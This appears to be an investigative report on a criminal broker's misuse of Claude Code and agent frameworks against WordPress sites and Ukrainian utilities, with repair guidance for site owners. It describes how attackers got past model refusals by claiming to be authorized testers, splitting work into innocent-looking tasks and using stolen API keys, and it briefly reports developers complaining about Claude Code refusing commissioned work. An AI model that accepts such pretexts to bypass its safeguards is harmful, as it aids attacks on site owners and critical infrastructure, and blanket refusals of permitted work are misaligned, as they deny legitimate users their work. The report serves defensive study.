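Anthropic may also know the broker as GTG-50020, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic's September misuse report describes GTG-50020 as a Russian-speaking criminal who works for money and has used a publicly available attack framework of the same kind as PentAGI, which anyone can download. But GTG-50020 attacked hotel booking platforms, financial technology companies and then AI companies, and nothing published links it to CyberXero.

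### Checking who opens an account

When somebody signs up, a provider can typically see an email address, a payment method and roughly where the connection comes from. These details may be false, and they don't show what the person intends to do. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba who used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train other models on them, far more accounts than a broker would need.

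An attacker can also use somebody else's account. A company whose software uses Claude identifies itself with an API key, which works like a password. Anthropic found that criminals collect these keys from phone apps, public code and hacked companies, then use or sell them. The owner pays for the attack, and the activity appears under the owner's name. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also had to lock ordinary customers out of their accounts because malware had stolen their logins. Stricter checks at sign-up wouldn't have helped, because the real owners would have passed them.

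Location checks also have problems. *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* (Wright, 2026) reports that around the end of June 2026, Reddit users complained about a mechanism in Claude Code that appeared to covertly flag people in China, using signs such as the computer's time zone. One user warned that a time-zone check could lead to sabotage or data theft. Someone could easily evade a similar check for Russia by changing a setting, and the check would miss a Russian speaker living elsewhere.

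### Refusing without knowing who owns the system

The model receives what the user types, along with the files and command results that Claude Code sends it. SOCRadar observed CyberXero trying to get around refusals, so the model seems to have refused some of the broker's requests. CyberXero presented the work as authorized testing.

That claim is hard to check because legitimate testers ask for the same things. A tester hired to examine the baker's website and a criminal both want to know which plugins are out of date and whether an intruder could use them to get in. The difference is that the tester has the baker's permission, usually in a contract that the model isn't given. Even if a tester supplied the contract, it wouldn't be proof, because a criminal could forge one.

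A provider could ask for proof that the user controls the site. Search engines do this before showing owners private statistics about their sites, for example by asking them to place a particular file on the site. This would have made it much harder to use the model openly against 4,708 strangers' sites. But someone who has broken into a site's admin panel may be able to place the file too. Testers also work on internal systems that a provider can't reach from outside, and they would need the client's help before every job.

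Attackers had already used this cover story in a 2025 espionage campaign, in which they posed as a legitimate cybersecurity firm and gave Claude small tasks that looked innocent on their own (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic therefore knew about the problem well before CyberXero's first known activity. Judging each request on its own can't solve it, because an attacker's request may be identical to an honest one.

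The model could refuse all work that resembles an attack, whoever asks. A recent dispute outside security suggests how customers might react. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reports that developers complained in the autumn that Claude Code had begun refusing to help recreate existing games. They objected to a blanket rule with no exemption, even for work a client had commissioned. Security testers would have a stronger complaint, because refusals could leave their clients with flaws that a criminal finds later.

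Refusals also have to come early, because once Claude Code has written a scanning program, the program can run without sending the model anything. Anthropic might have seen CyberXero's script being written and its results afterward, but not the 61 seconds in which the script planted the web shells.

### Monitoring use over time

Monitoring across sessions can reveal misuse that isn't apparent in a single conversation. One person might own a web shop in Poland, but couldn't plausibly also own a heating company in Kharkiv and thousands of unrelated WordPress sites. A provider that compared the sessions could notice this without having to judge any one request. This would be harder if the broker spread the work over several accounts or used models from several companies.

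Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts, about two a day, for breaking its rules on cyberattacks. It identified them through automated safeguards and investigators. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stand out by how they orchestrate the AI's work rather than by their technical skill, and it has since widened its detection to look for this. CyberXero's 51 agents were presumably the kind of arrangement it had in mind. But honest testers use teams of agents too, so the arrangement could only be a reason to look more closely.

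The September report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and gives the best public view of what this monitoring catches. It includes influence campaigns and fraud as well as hacking.

GTG-20006 is Anthropic's name for the group it linked to Midnight Blizzard. Anthropic identified more than 20 organizations that the group had targeted, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. That count includes organizations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance, so it doesn't support Otto's statement that the campaign "hit" more than 20. The group still took mail records from at least eight organizations and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

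Anthropic's report doesn't give the dates on which GTG-20006 started or stopped using Claude, though it gives clearer durations for other cases. The report covers about nine months, but that period spans all its cases. The group spent several days just working out how a stolen drone vision system was built, and it repeatedly rebuilt its malware when security products detected it, so it used Claude for more than a few days and probably for much longer.

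| Case | Access to Claude | Known duration | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, Russia-linked spies | Accounts that Anthropic later blocked | No dates given | More than 20 organizations targeted |
| GTG-50029, a French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen API keys | One month | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Included API keys stolen from victims | About three weeks on one key | Further attacks, including a break-in at a French retail chain |
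| GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal | Included API keys stolen from an AI vendor | About four days for one campaign | Attacks on roughly 30 AI companies |

An attack can take much less than a month. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An alarm raised a day later would have been too late for that victim, though it could have protected the next one. If CyberXero's requests were going to Anthropic's models, Anthropic would have had months to notice them.

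Anthropic chose the cases in its report because they were notable and new, and warns that they aren't typical. Martin (2026) points out in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that the report has no overall figures on the misuse Anthropic detects. Even a complete list of bans would leave out the attackers Anthropic missed. So although the report shows that monitoring can uncover serious operations, it can't be used to estimate CyberXero's chances of going unnoticed.

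### Banning accounts and warning victims

A ban closes the attacker's account and stops any work that depends on it, but it doesn't remove the attacker's existing access to hacked sites. If Anthropic had banned CyberXero a minute after the broker planted the 32 web shells, all of them would have kept working.

Investigators also need time to find all of an attacker's accounts. In the 2025 espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. When an attacker uses stolen keys, the provider has to block the attacker without disrupting the customer, whose software may stop working if the key is disabled. Some suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched to a victim's keys as soon as they had stolen them, so banning their own accounts would have achieved little.

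Warning victims may do more good than a ban, because a victim can remove the intruder. Anthropic notified affected organizations in the 2025 case and contacted victims of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. According to The Insider, Anthropic responded to GTG-20006 by blocking accounts and sharing information with state authorities and industry partners. Public reports don't establish how many of that group's targets received a warning, or how soon.

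To warn victims, the provider first has to know who they are. A session about a Kharkiv heating company probably contains its name or web address, and one message to CERT-UA might have been enough to alert the company. Warning the targets of the automated campaign would have been harder. If the list of 4,708 targets stayed in a file that only a script read, Anthropic would never have received it. Even with the list, Anthropic would have had to reach hundreds of small site owners, who could easily mistake an unexpected email from an AI company for a scam. Hosting companies could pass on such warnings more easily because they already know their customers.

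A public report can help victims whom the provider can't identify. Martin notes that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI in similar reports, published technical traces that security teams can search for in their own systems. He also quotes David Agranovich, who works on adversarial security at Google, as arguing that companies will stop sharing such findings unless somebody rewards or requires it. Agranovich complains that press coverage blames the company for misuse that the public knows about only because the company investigated it. That is a fair point about GTG-20006, but the public learned of the CyberXero misuse from SOCRadar.

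### Restricting the strongest models

A provider can also keep its models' most dangerous capabilities from most users. Anthropic gives selected defenders access to the cybersecurity capabilities of its Mythos 5 model and has been widening that group, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The provider checks each organization once, in advance, rather than having the model infer from each request whether the user is honest.

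There is some evidence that the restriction works. The attackers in the September report's hacking cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model and failed each time, which suggests that at least one criminal thought the newer models were worth a great deal of effort. However, attackers may have misused those models without Anthropic noticing.

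Restricting the newest models can slow the discovery of new flaws, but it offers little protection to sites that haven't installed updates for known ones. The CyberXero broker used publicly known flaws, for which an older model or an ordinary script may be good enough. GTG-20006 also managed without the newest models.

Defenders can use the stronger models to reduce the number of flaws. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) launched a program that provides models and engineers to defenders of critical infrastructure, and another that regularly scans open-source projects for free. WordPress and many of its plugins are open source, so their developers could benefit if they are eligible. Somebody still has to write each fix and get it installed, and Anthropic concedes that an earlier effort with partners uncovered many vulnerabilities but hasn't reduced the risk enough.

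### Would stricter controls have stopped CyberXero?

People who favor stricter controls argue that such controls make attacks harder even when they can't stop every one. A broker who loses an account has to get another, set up the agents again and risk detection a second time. The criminal trade in stolen keys supports this argument, because few people would pay for access they could easily get another way. It also shows that many criminals can still afford access.

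The opposing argument is that the controls mainly burden honest users. A professional tester has a company name to protect and will probably obey a refusal or wait for approval, while a criminal tries another account or another model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without sending requests to a provider or being supervised by the model's maker. The thief in the Gambit case combined Claude with two Chinese models. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found attackers using NextChat, an open-source interface for working with several models and comparing them. NextChat let the attackers keep their prompts on their own servers, though a commercial provider would still receive any request they sent to its model.

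One of Anthropic's cases suggests that some customers can't easily tell Claude from another model. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model, while stealing the customers' logins. Anthropic doesn't report how many buyers noticed the switch. If the substitute was good enough for many of them, losing Claude might have been only a minor setback for a criminal with simple needs.

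Stricter controls would probably have affected the two CyberXero campaigns differently, and might have protected the Ukrainian utilities more than the owners of small websites. The automated campaign could mostly run on scripts, which a weaker model could help write. Losing access to Claude would have hurt the broker more in the Ukrainian campaign if the reconnaissance relied on a stronger model than that. The Ukrainian campaign also gave Anthropic its best chance of noticing, because one person is unlikely to own the systems of several Ukrainian energy companies.

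The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI, an open-source platform for testing security with AI agents, in late September and withdrew it in November. The withdrawal was a test of what happens when a maker removes an attack tool altogether. The platform came with a warning to use it only on systems that the user owned or had permission to test, but attackers ignored it. In one campaign that the security company Kaspersky found, they went from reconnaissance to full control of networks at educational organizations in Africa and Latin America.

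ThreatBook announced on 26 November that it was discontinuing the open-source version, and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub. The removal did not affect attackers who already had the tool. Other users had by then made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026), and independent copies were still available four days later.

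The withdrawal may still have some effect over time. The copies will become outdated unless somebody maintains them, and newcomers now have to find one and decide whether to trust it. ThreatBook warned that the copies might not be safe, which could worry criminals as well as honest testers. It is too early to measure these effects. Attackers also have alternatives, since Italian and Swiss authorities had warned days earlier about automated attacks using several such tools, including PentAGI.

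Honest users of the free version have to choose between an unsupported copy and a commercial product. ThreatBook's *News Releases* present CyberStrikeAI Pro as the replacement, so the company had a business reason as well as a security reason to withdraw the free version. A small charity that used the free version to test its own website may not be able to afford Pro.

Controls on models can still help despite CyberStrikeAI's survival, because an attack framework needs a language model to make its decisions. CyberXero's copy of PentAGI used a model through a provider's interface, so some company received those requests and could have examined them. To avoid that kind of monitoring, an attacker must also run the model privately, which takes more skill and, for the larger models, expensive hardware.

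## Checking and repairing a WordPress site

Only a site's owner or hosting company can remove what an attacker left behind, even if a model provider bans the attacker. A rogue administrator account or a web shell needs the same repairs whoever planted it, so the owner doesn't need to prove that CyberXero was responsible. The order of the repairs matters because some destroy evidence and others achieve nothing while the intruder still has access.

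### Dating the exposure

The WordPress dashboard shows which version a site runs today, but the owner also needs to know when the site was updated. WordPress normally emails the administrator after an automatic update, and the hosting company's records or the dates on the files may also show when it happened.

WordPress forced the wp2shell update on affected sites, but Wordfence's *PSA* (2026) urged owners to confirm that it had worked. All IT Services, an Australian company that manages WordPress sites, finds that owners most often miss updates because a developer once turned them off to protect a custom theme. Owners may not know this if someone else built the site.

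Even a short delay in installing the fix is a reason to check the site for a break-in, because the first probes came within hours of its release on 17 July.

The July fix is no longer enough, because Hive Pro's *Weekly Threat Digest* (2026) lists another flaw in WordPress itself, CVE-2026-64638, from mid-August. The owner should also check every plugin and look for forgotten copies of the site. Wordfence often sees infections on sites whose owners kept the main copy up to date but left an old one in a publicly accessible folder.

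### Saving logs and a copy

Many hosting companies delete access logs after a few weeks, so the owner should ask for them before doing anything else. The most useful logs start on 17 July or earlier. If those are gone, the owner should save whatever remains, along with any login and firewall records.

WordPress.org's *Help I think I've been hacked* recommends writing down what looked wrong, when, and in which time zone. Servers often record times in UTC, three hours behind Kyiv in summer, so a login recorded at 5 a.m. may be from an employee who logged in at 8 a.m. Kyiv time. The guide also recommends copying the whole site before cleaning it, even if it is infected. The owner should keep this copy off the server and label it so that nobody restores it by mistake.

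An update can overwrite files that show how the intruder got in, so it is better to make the copy first if that takes only a few minutes. But if the site is still vulnerable, the update shouldn't wait a day for the copy. CERT.at (2026), Austria's computer emergency response team, lists temporary ways to block the wp2shell attack, such as a firewall rule, but warns that they can disrupt the site and are only for emergencies.

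### Looking for an intruder

Most of the signs of a break-in also have innocent causes.

| Sign | Innocent causes | More suspicious if |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown administrator | A former developer, the hosting company's support staff, or a service that manages the site | The name looks random, the account dates from the exposure period, and nobody can explain it |
| New or changed server files | An update, a translation, or a plugin that saves temporary files | A program file appears among uploaded images or in WordPress's own folders |
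| Unexpected plugin | The hosting company or a theme installed it | It has no known publisher or purchase record |
| Altered checkout page | The payment company changed its form, or a colleague added a visitor-counting tool | The page asks for card details that customers normally enter on the payment company's site |
| Unusual outgoing traffic | Backups, email, payments or update checks | The destination is unknown and the traffic began after another suspicious change |

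The owner should ask colleagues and the developer about each sign before deleting anything. One strange file may be harmless, but a new administrator, a new plugin and a connection to an unknown server within the same minute would be hard to explain innocently.

The dashboard's list of administrators may be incomplete, because malicious code can hide an account, but a technician can check the database directly. *WordPress adware*, an investigation by staff at Politehnica Bucharest, describes an administrator account whose password was stored in a format that WordPress doesn't use. The staff concluded that the intruder had probably written the account straight into the database. The account had no recorded logins, although the intruder could have deleted those records.

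A technician can check WordPress's own files against WordPress.org's reference checksums, short codes that change if a file changes. This is a good test of those files, but it doesn't cover uploaded files, the database or most paid plugins. Mishcon de Reya's *Critical WordPress vulnerabilities drive active global exploitation* also recommends looking for suspicious program files in the cache folder. Caching plugins sometimes put legitimate program files there, so the technician has to examine what each file contains.

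The access logs can show attempts to use wp2shell. The University of Toronto's *CanSSOC advisory* treats certain successful responses to batch requests as strong signs of a break-in. WordPress's own editing tools can also send batch requests, so a successful response to a visitor who isn't logged in is more worrying than one to a logged-in editor. The advisory also lists requests from software that identifies itself as wp2shell among the likely signs of compromise. That label seems too strong for a request that failed, especially since the advisory describes heavy scanning with no intrusion afterward.

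If the owner or a technician controls the server, Triskele Labs (2026) recommends watching for unexpected programs that the web server starts. These can be a sign of a web shell, but some image and backup plugins also start programs, so the technician needs to know what is normal for the site.

### Using SOCRadar's indicators

Indicators are traces, such as addresses and file names, that help others recognize the same attacker. The Hacker News reproduces one address from SOCRadar's report, that of the server with the open directory, but doesn't say whether this server also attacked websites. CyberXero used eight machines and could have scanned from another one, so the absence of this address from a site's logs doesn't prove that the site wasn't attacked.

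Finding the address in a log doesn't prove a break-in either. The visit may have been a failed scan, and a hosting company can later rent the same address to someone else. An owner who finds it should check what the visitor requested, how the site responded and what changed afterward. Blocking the address is sensible, but it won't stop a broker who moves to another server.

The administrator account and the plugin that CyberXero left behind are better clues because they would be on the site itself. But part of the account name was random, and the broker could easily change the rest for the next run, so checking every administrator is safer than searching for one name.

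The owner could also ask SOCRadar, directly or through a national cybersecurity agency, whether the site is among the 429. If it is, that would be much stronger evidence than a matching address. If it isn't, the owner still can't rule out CyberXero, because the 429 came from a single run.

### Taking the site offline

If the only problem is an overdue update, the owner can usually install it and keep the site running during the checks. Taking an uncompromised online shop offline for a week would cost sales without protecting anyone.

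An altered checkout page could expose every new customer's card details, so the owner should close the checkout at once, and the whole site if malicious code may be running elsewhere on it. The owner should also take the site offline at once if it is sending visitors to scams or spreading malware. A confirmed web shell is also a good reason to go offline, since the intruder can use it to add a card skimmer at any time.

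Perishable Press recommends closing the site through the web server's settings instead of a maintenance plugin, because the intruder may have changed the plugins too. The hosting company can do this if the owner doesn't know how. Blocking visitors is better than shutting the server down immediately, because a shutdown erases its working memory, which may contain evidence.

The Hacker News' *WordPress Backdoor Rebuilds Itself After Cleanup Using Files, Database, and Shared Memory* (2026) describes a backdoor that could restore itself from files, the database or shared memory, so deleting the visible file wouldn't have been enough to remove it.

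### Deciding whether to call in responders

Wordfence's *If your site is hacked* advises owners to clean a site themselves only if they are comfortable with files, databases and command-line tools. The advice is sound, though Wordfence benefits from it because it sells cleaning services. A small site with one rogue account and good backups may need only a competent developer. An online shop whose checkout was altered needs someone who can work out which customers were affected, and its contract with the payment company may require an approved investigator.

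Owners should also get help if the malware returns. *Cleaning 60+ WordPress Installs on a Fully-Infected WHM Server* (Dubey, 2026) describes a server where file scans found nothing, but rogue administrators reappeared an hour later. The server held 22 hosting accounts, so an owner who could see only one might never have found the whole infection.

Before hiring a responder, the owner should ask whether the work includes finding out how the intruder got in. A cheap service that only deletes the files a scanner flagged may have to repeat the work the next day.

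### Cleaning or restoring

In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) gave advice on web shells in an alert about a different campaign against websites. Paganini (2026), in *Australia Alerts Organizations to Ongoing CMS Exploitation Attacks*, reports that the agency told site owners to do more than delete a web shell. They should also trace the break-in through the logs, look for extra accounts, and restore a known-good backup before bringing the server back online. An intruder keeps access if the owner only deletes the web shell or only updates the vulnerable plugin.

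The best backup to restore is one made before the break-in, which may have happened long before anyone noticed it. If an intruder planted a web shell on 20 July and the owner noticed in October, restoring a backup from September would bring the web shell back. A backup from 16 July predates the known wp2shell attacks but could still contain an older infection. It also contains the vulnerable version of WordPress, so the owner has to update WordPress before reconnecting the site.

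Restoring a July database backup in October would erase three months of orders. Packt, in an older WordPress handbook, describes a busy site's choice as weighing this loss against the risk of keeping an infected database. A shop can often replace the program files and keep its current database, once someone has checked the database for rogue accounts, malicious code and changed settings. If the infection returns, the shop can restore the older database and add the missing orders by hand.

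If there is no clean backup, replacing all the program files is usually safer than removing suspicious ones one by one. WordPress.org recommends replacing WordPress's two main program folders through a file-transfer program. The dashboard's reinstall button may only overwrite existing files and leave behind any that the intruder added. To avoid leaving those files in place, the technician should delete the old folders before copying in the new ones. The technician should also get fresh copies of plugins and themes from their publishers. The folder of uploaded images has to stay, so the technician should check it separately for program files.

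WordPress.org also recommends reinstalling the version the site was already using, since a different one may break it. After wp2shell, doing so could restore the flaw. A reasonable compromise is to install the newest security release in the same series, then move to the current version once everything works. A site on 6.9.4, for example, would first get 6.9.5 or a later 6.9 release. Ampcus Cyber's *Large-Scale Webshell Campaign Exploits 17 CVEs Across CMS Platforms* also puts updating the site before reconnecting it.

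### Replacing passwords, sessions and keys

Updates don't stop an intruder who has a valid password. The administrator logins recovered in the website-hacking course that SOCRadar investigated covered 606,591 domains. Anyone with one of those logins could have signed in even if the site was fully updated.

WordPress.org recommends changing passwords when the owner discovers the break-in and again after cleaning the site, because malware on the site could capture the first new passwords. These include the passwords for the hosting account, file transfer and the database. The owner should first scan the computer they will use, since malware there could also steal the passwords.

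An intruder may still have access after the owner changes the passwords. WordPress uses secret keys in its configuration file to recognize people who have already logged in, so replacing these keys logs everyone out. Other programs may have their own passwords or keys for the site, and the owner has to cancel those separately.

This autumn, attackers used stolen keys for UpdraftCentral, a service for managing many sites from one place, to install backdoors on WordPress sites, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Abuse UpdraftCentral Keys to Plant Backdoors on WordPress Sites* (2026). Somebody had broken into the website of the service's maker, TeamUpdraft, so even a site owner who had made no mistakes could need new keys. After a break-in, the owner should also replace the keys for payments, email and backups, because an intruder who can read the site's files or database can probably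 read those too.

### Telling other people

The site's owner should tell the hosting company about the break-in first, because the company may have logs that the owner can't see and other sites on the same server may be infected. If the checkout page has changed, the owner should also tell the payment company the same day so that it can look for fraud.

National cybersecurity agencies also take reports, and several reports from small shops may reveal a campaign that no single owner could recognize. An owner who pays another company to run the site should send that company the ACSC alert and ask what it has done in response, because it may not have checked the site unless a customer asked.

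The duty to report a theft of personal data depends on the country. Ukraine's 2010 law sets no general deadline. The European Union requires a business to report within 72 hours, even if its investigation is unfinished, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

Customers need to know which data the intruder may have copied, for what period, and what they can do about it. If the site redirected visitors or spread malware, people who never bought anything may also need a warning. An owner who has found only a missed update has no reason yet to tell customers that their data was stolen.

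### Watching for a return

The owner should check the administrators, plugins and changed files every day for the first week or two, then weekly for several months, in case someone who bought access tries to use it later. Failed logins to a deleted account would be a warning that somebody still has the old login details.

It helps to save a list of the site's files and their checksums right after cleaning, so the owner can later spot changed files and check whether an update explains the changes.

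The ACSC recommends making website folders read-only where possible, so that an intruder can't easily plant a file in them. This can also block automatic updates, which the agency recommends where the owner can easily undo a faulty one. If the site has a technician, they can unlock the folders for each update. For an owner who rarely logs in, automatic updates are probably more valuable than read-only folders.

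### Example: a late update and a clean scan

Suppose the baker sells cakes online and uses the Support Board plugin to answer customers' questions. On 30 March 2026, three weeks after INCIBE disclosed the plugin's database flaw and its fix, the baker installs the fixed version, 3.7.8. In October the baker reads about CyberXero and runs a malware scan, which finds nothing.

CyberXero probably didn't use this flaw against the shop, because its earliest known activity was in July, about three months after the update. But the fix had been available since February 2025, so the shop had been vulnerable for much longer than three weeks, and another intruder could have used the flaw in that time.

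The baker can't conclude that Support Board was safe in July. Wordfence's *Support Board* lists two flaws, each rated 9.8 out of 10, that affect versions up to 3.8.0, including the baker's 3.7.8. One lets a stranger delete files, and the other lets a stranger bypass permission checks on sites that still use the plugin's default secret key. Another 9.8 flaw, which Wordfence dates to 1 June 2026, affects every version before 3.8.9. The public accounts don't connect CyberXero with any of these flaws, but a broker already looking for outdated copies of Support Board could have tried them.

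The clean scan offers little reassurance. Wordfence reports that its scanner, with the paid signatures, detects over 99% of the more than 4.4 million malicious samples in its own collection. That is a good result for known malware, but it doesn't show how well the scanner would recognize a new web shell. The Support Board flaw also let attackers read the database without planting a file, so a scan could be clean after a theft. CVE-2026-4815 is missing from Wordfence's vulnerability list for the plugin, so a tool that relied on that list wouldn't have warned the baker about it.

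The baker should install the current version of Support Board, find out when WordPress received the wp2shell fix, and review the site's administrator accounts and plugins. If WordPress was updated on the first evening, the baker recognizes all the accounts, and complete logs since July show nothing unusual, then a break-in by CyberXero is unlikely and the shop can stay open.

If the hosting company kept only 30 days of logs, the baker can't rule out a theft in the summer. Replacing the passwords and keys is still worthwhile, because it would shut out anyone who had copied them. But missing logs aren't evidence of a break-in, and the baker shouldn't report one to customers on that basis alone.

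### What a utility should do differently

A utility should bring in experienced responders and contact CERT-UA, or the equivalent agency in its country, before anyone starts deleting files. An intruder who notices a partial cleanup may hide elsewhere in the network or do damage before losing access. ACSC's *Web Shells* (2015) warns that web shells can lead to wider network compromise and describes serious incidents in which criminals and more advanced groups used them.

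Responders first need to find out which other systems the website can connect to. If it is connected to the billing system or the office network, they should cut that connection and preserve the server for examination. They also need to check employees' remote access, suppliers' accounts and routers. A month of website logs isn't enough, given the long delay between the break-in and the attack in Lviv.

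Industrial systems need more caution. Disconnecting the heating controllers may stop an intruder, but it could also leave operators unable to see or adjust the pumps. In winter, a badly planned shutdown could leave homes as cold as a successful attack would. Engineers should first confirm that the equipment can run safely under local control and have staff on site. They can then compare the controllers' programs and settings with copies stored offline.

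The utility has to establish what customer data left its network even if it finds no web shell, because an intruder with a stolen database password may never have touched the website's files. Database logs, unusually large transfers and unexplained backup files can help show which records an intruder copied.

The organizations in the CyberXero case have another source of evidence, because SOCRadar found the stolen data itself. The Kharkiv heating provider could ask for its part of the data, through CERT-UA if necessary, and compare it with its own database. The newest entry would help date the theft, and the columns would show which kinds of information were stolen, so the provider could tell subscribers. The seven scouted companies could ask which of their login pages and employees appear in the broker's notes, and check those first.

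A utility should warn customers through channels they already know, such as paper bills and the city's dispatch service. It shouldn't send them a link to confirm their details, since scammers would send the same kind of message.

Responders should keep working after the website is back online. SSSCIP found that attackers who return to earlier victims sometimes get in again because nobody has completely removed the original cause of the breach. A Ukrainian heating company should therefore keep up the extra monitoring at least until the heating season ends.
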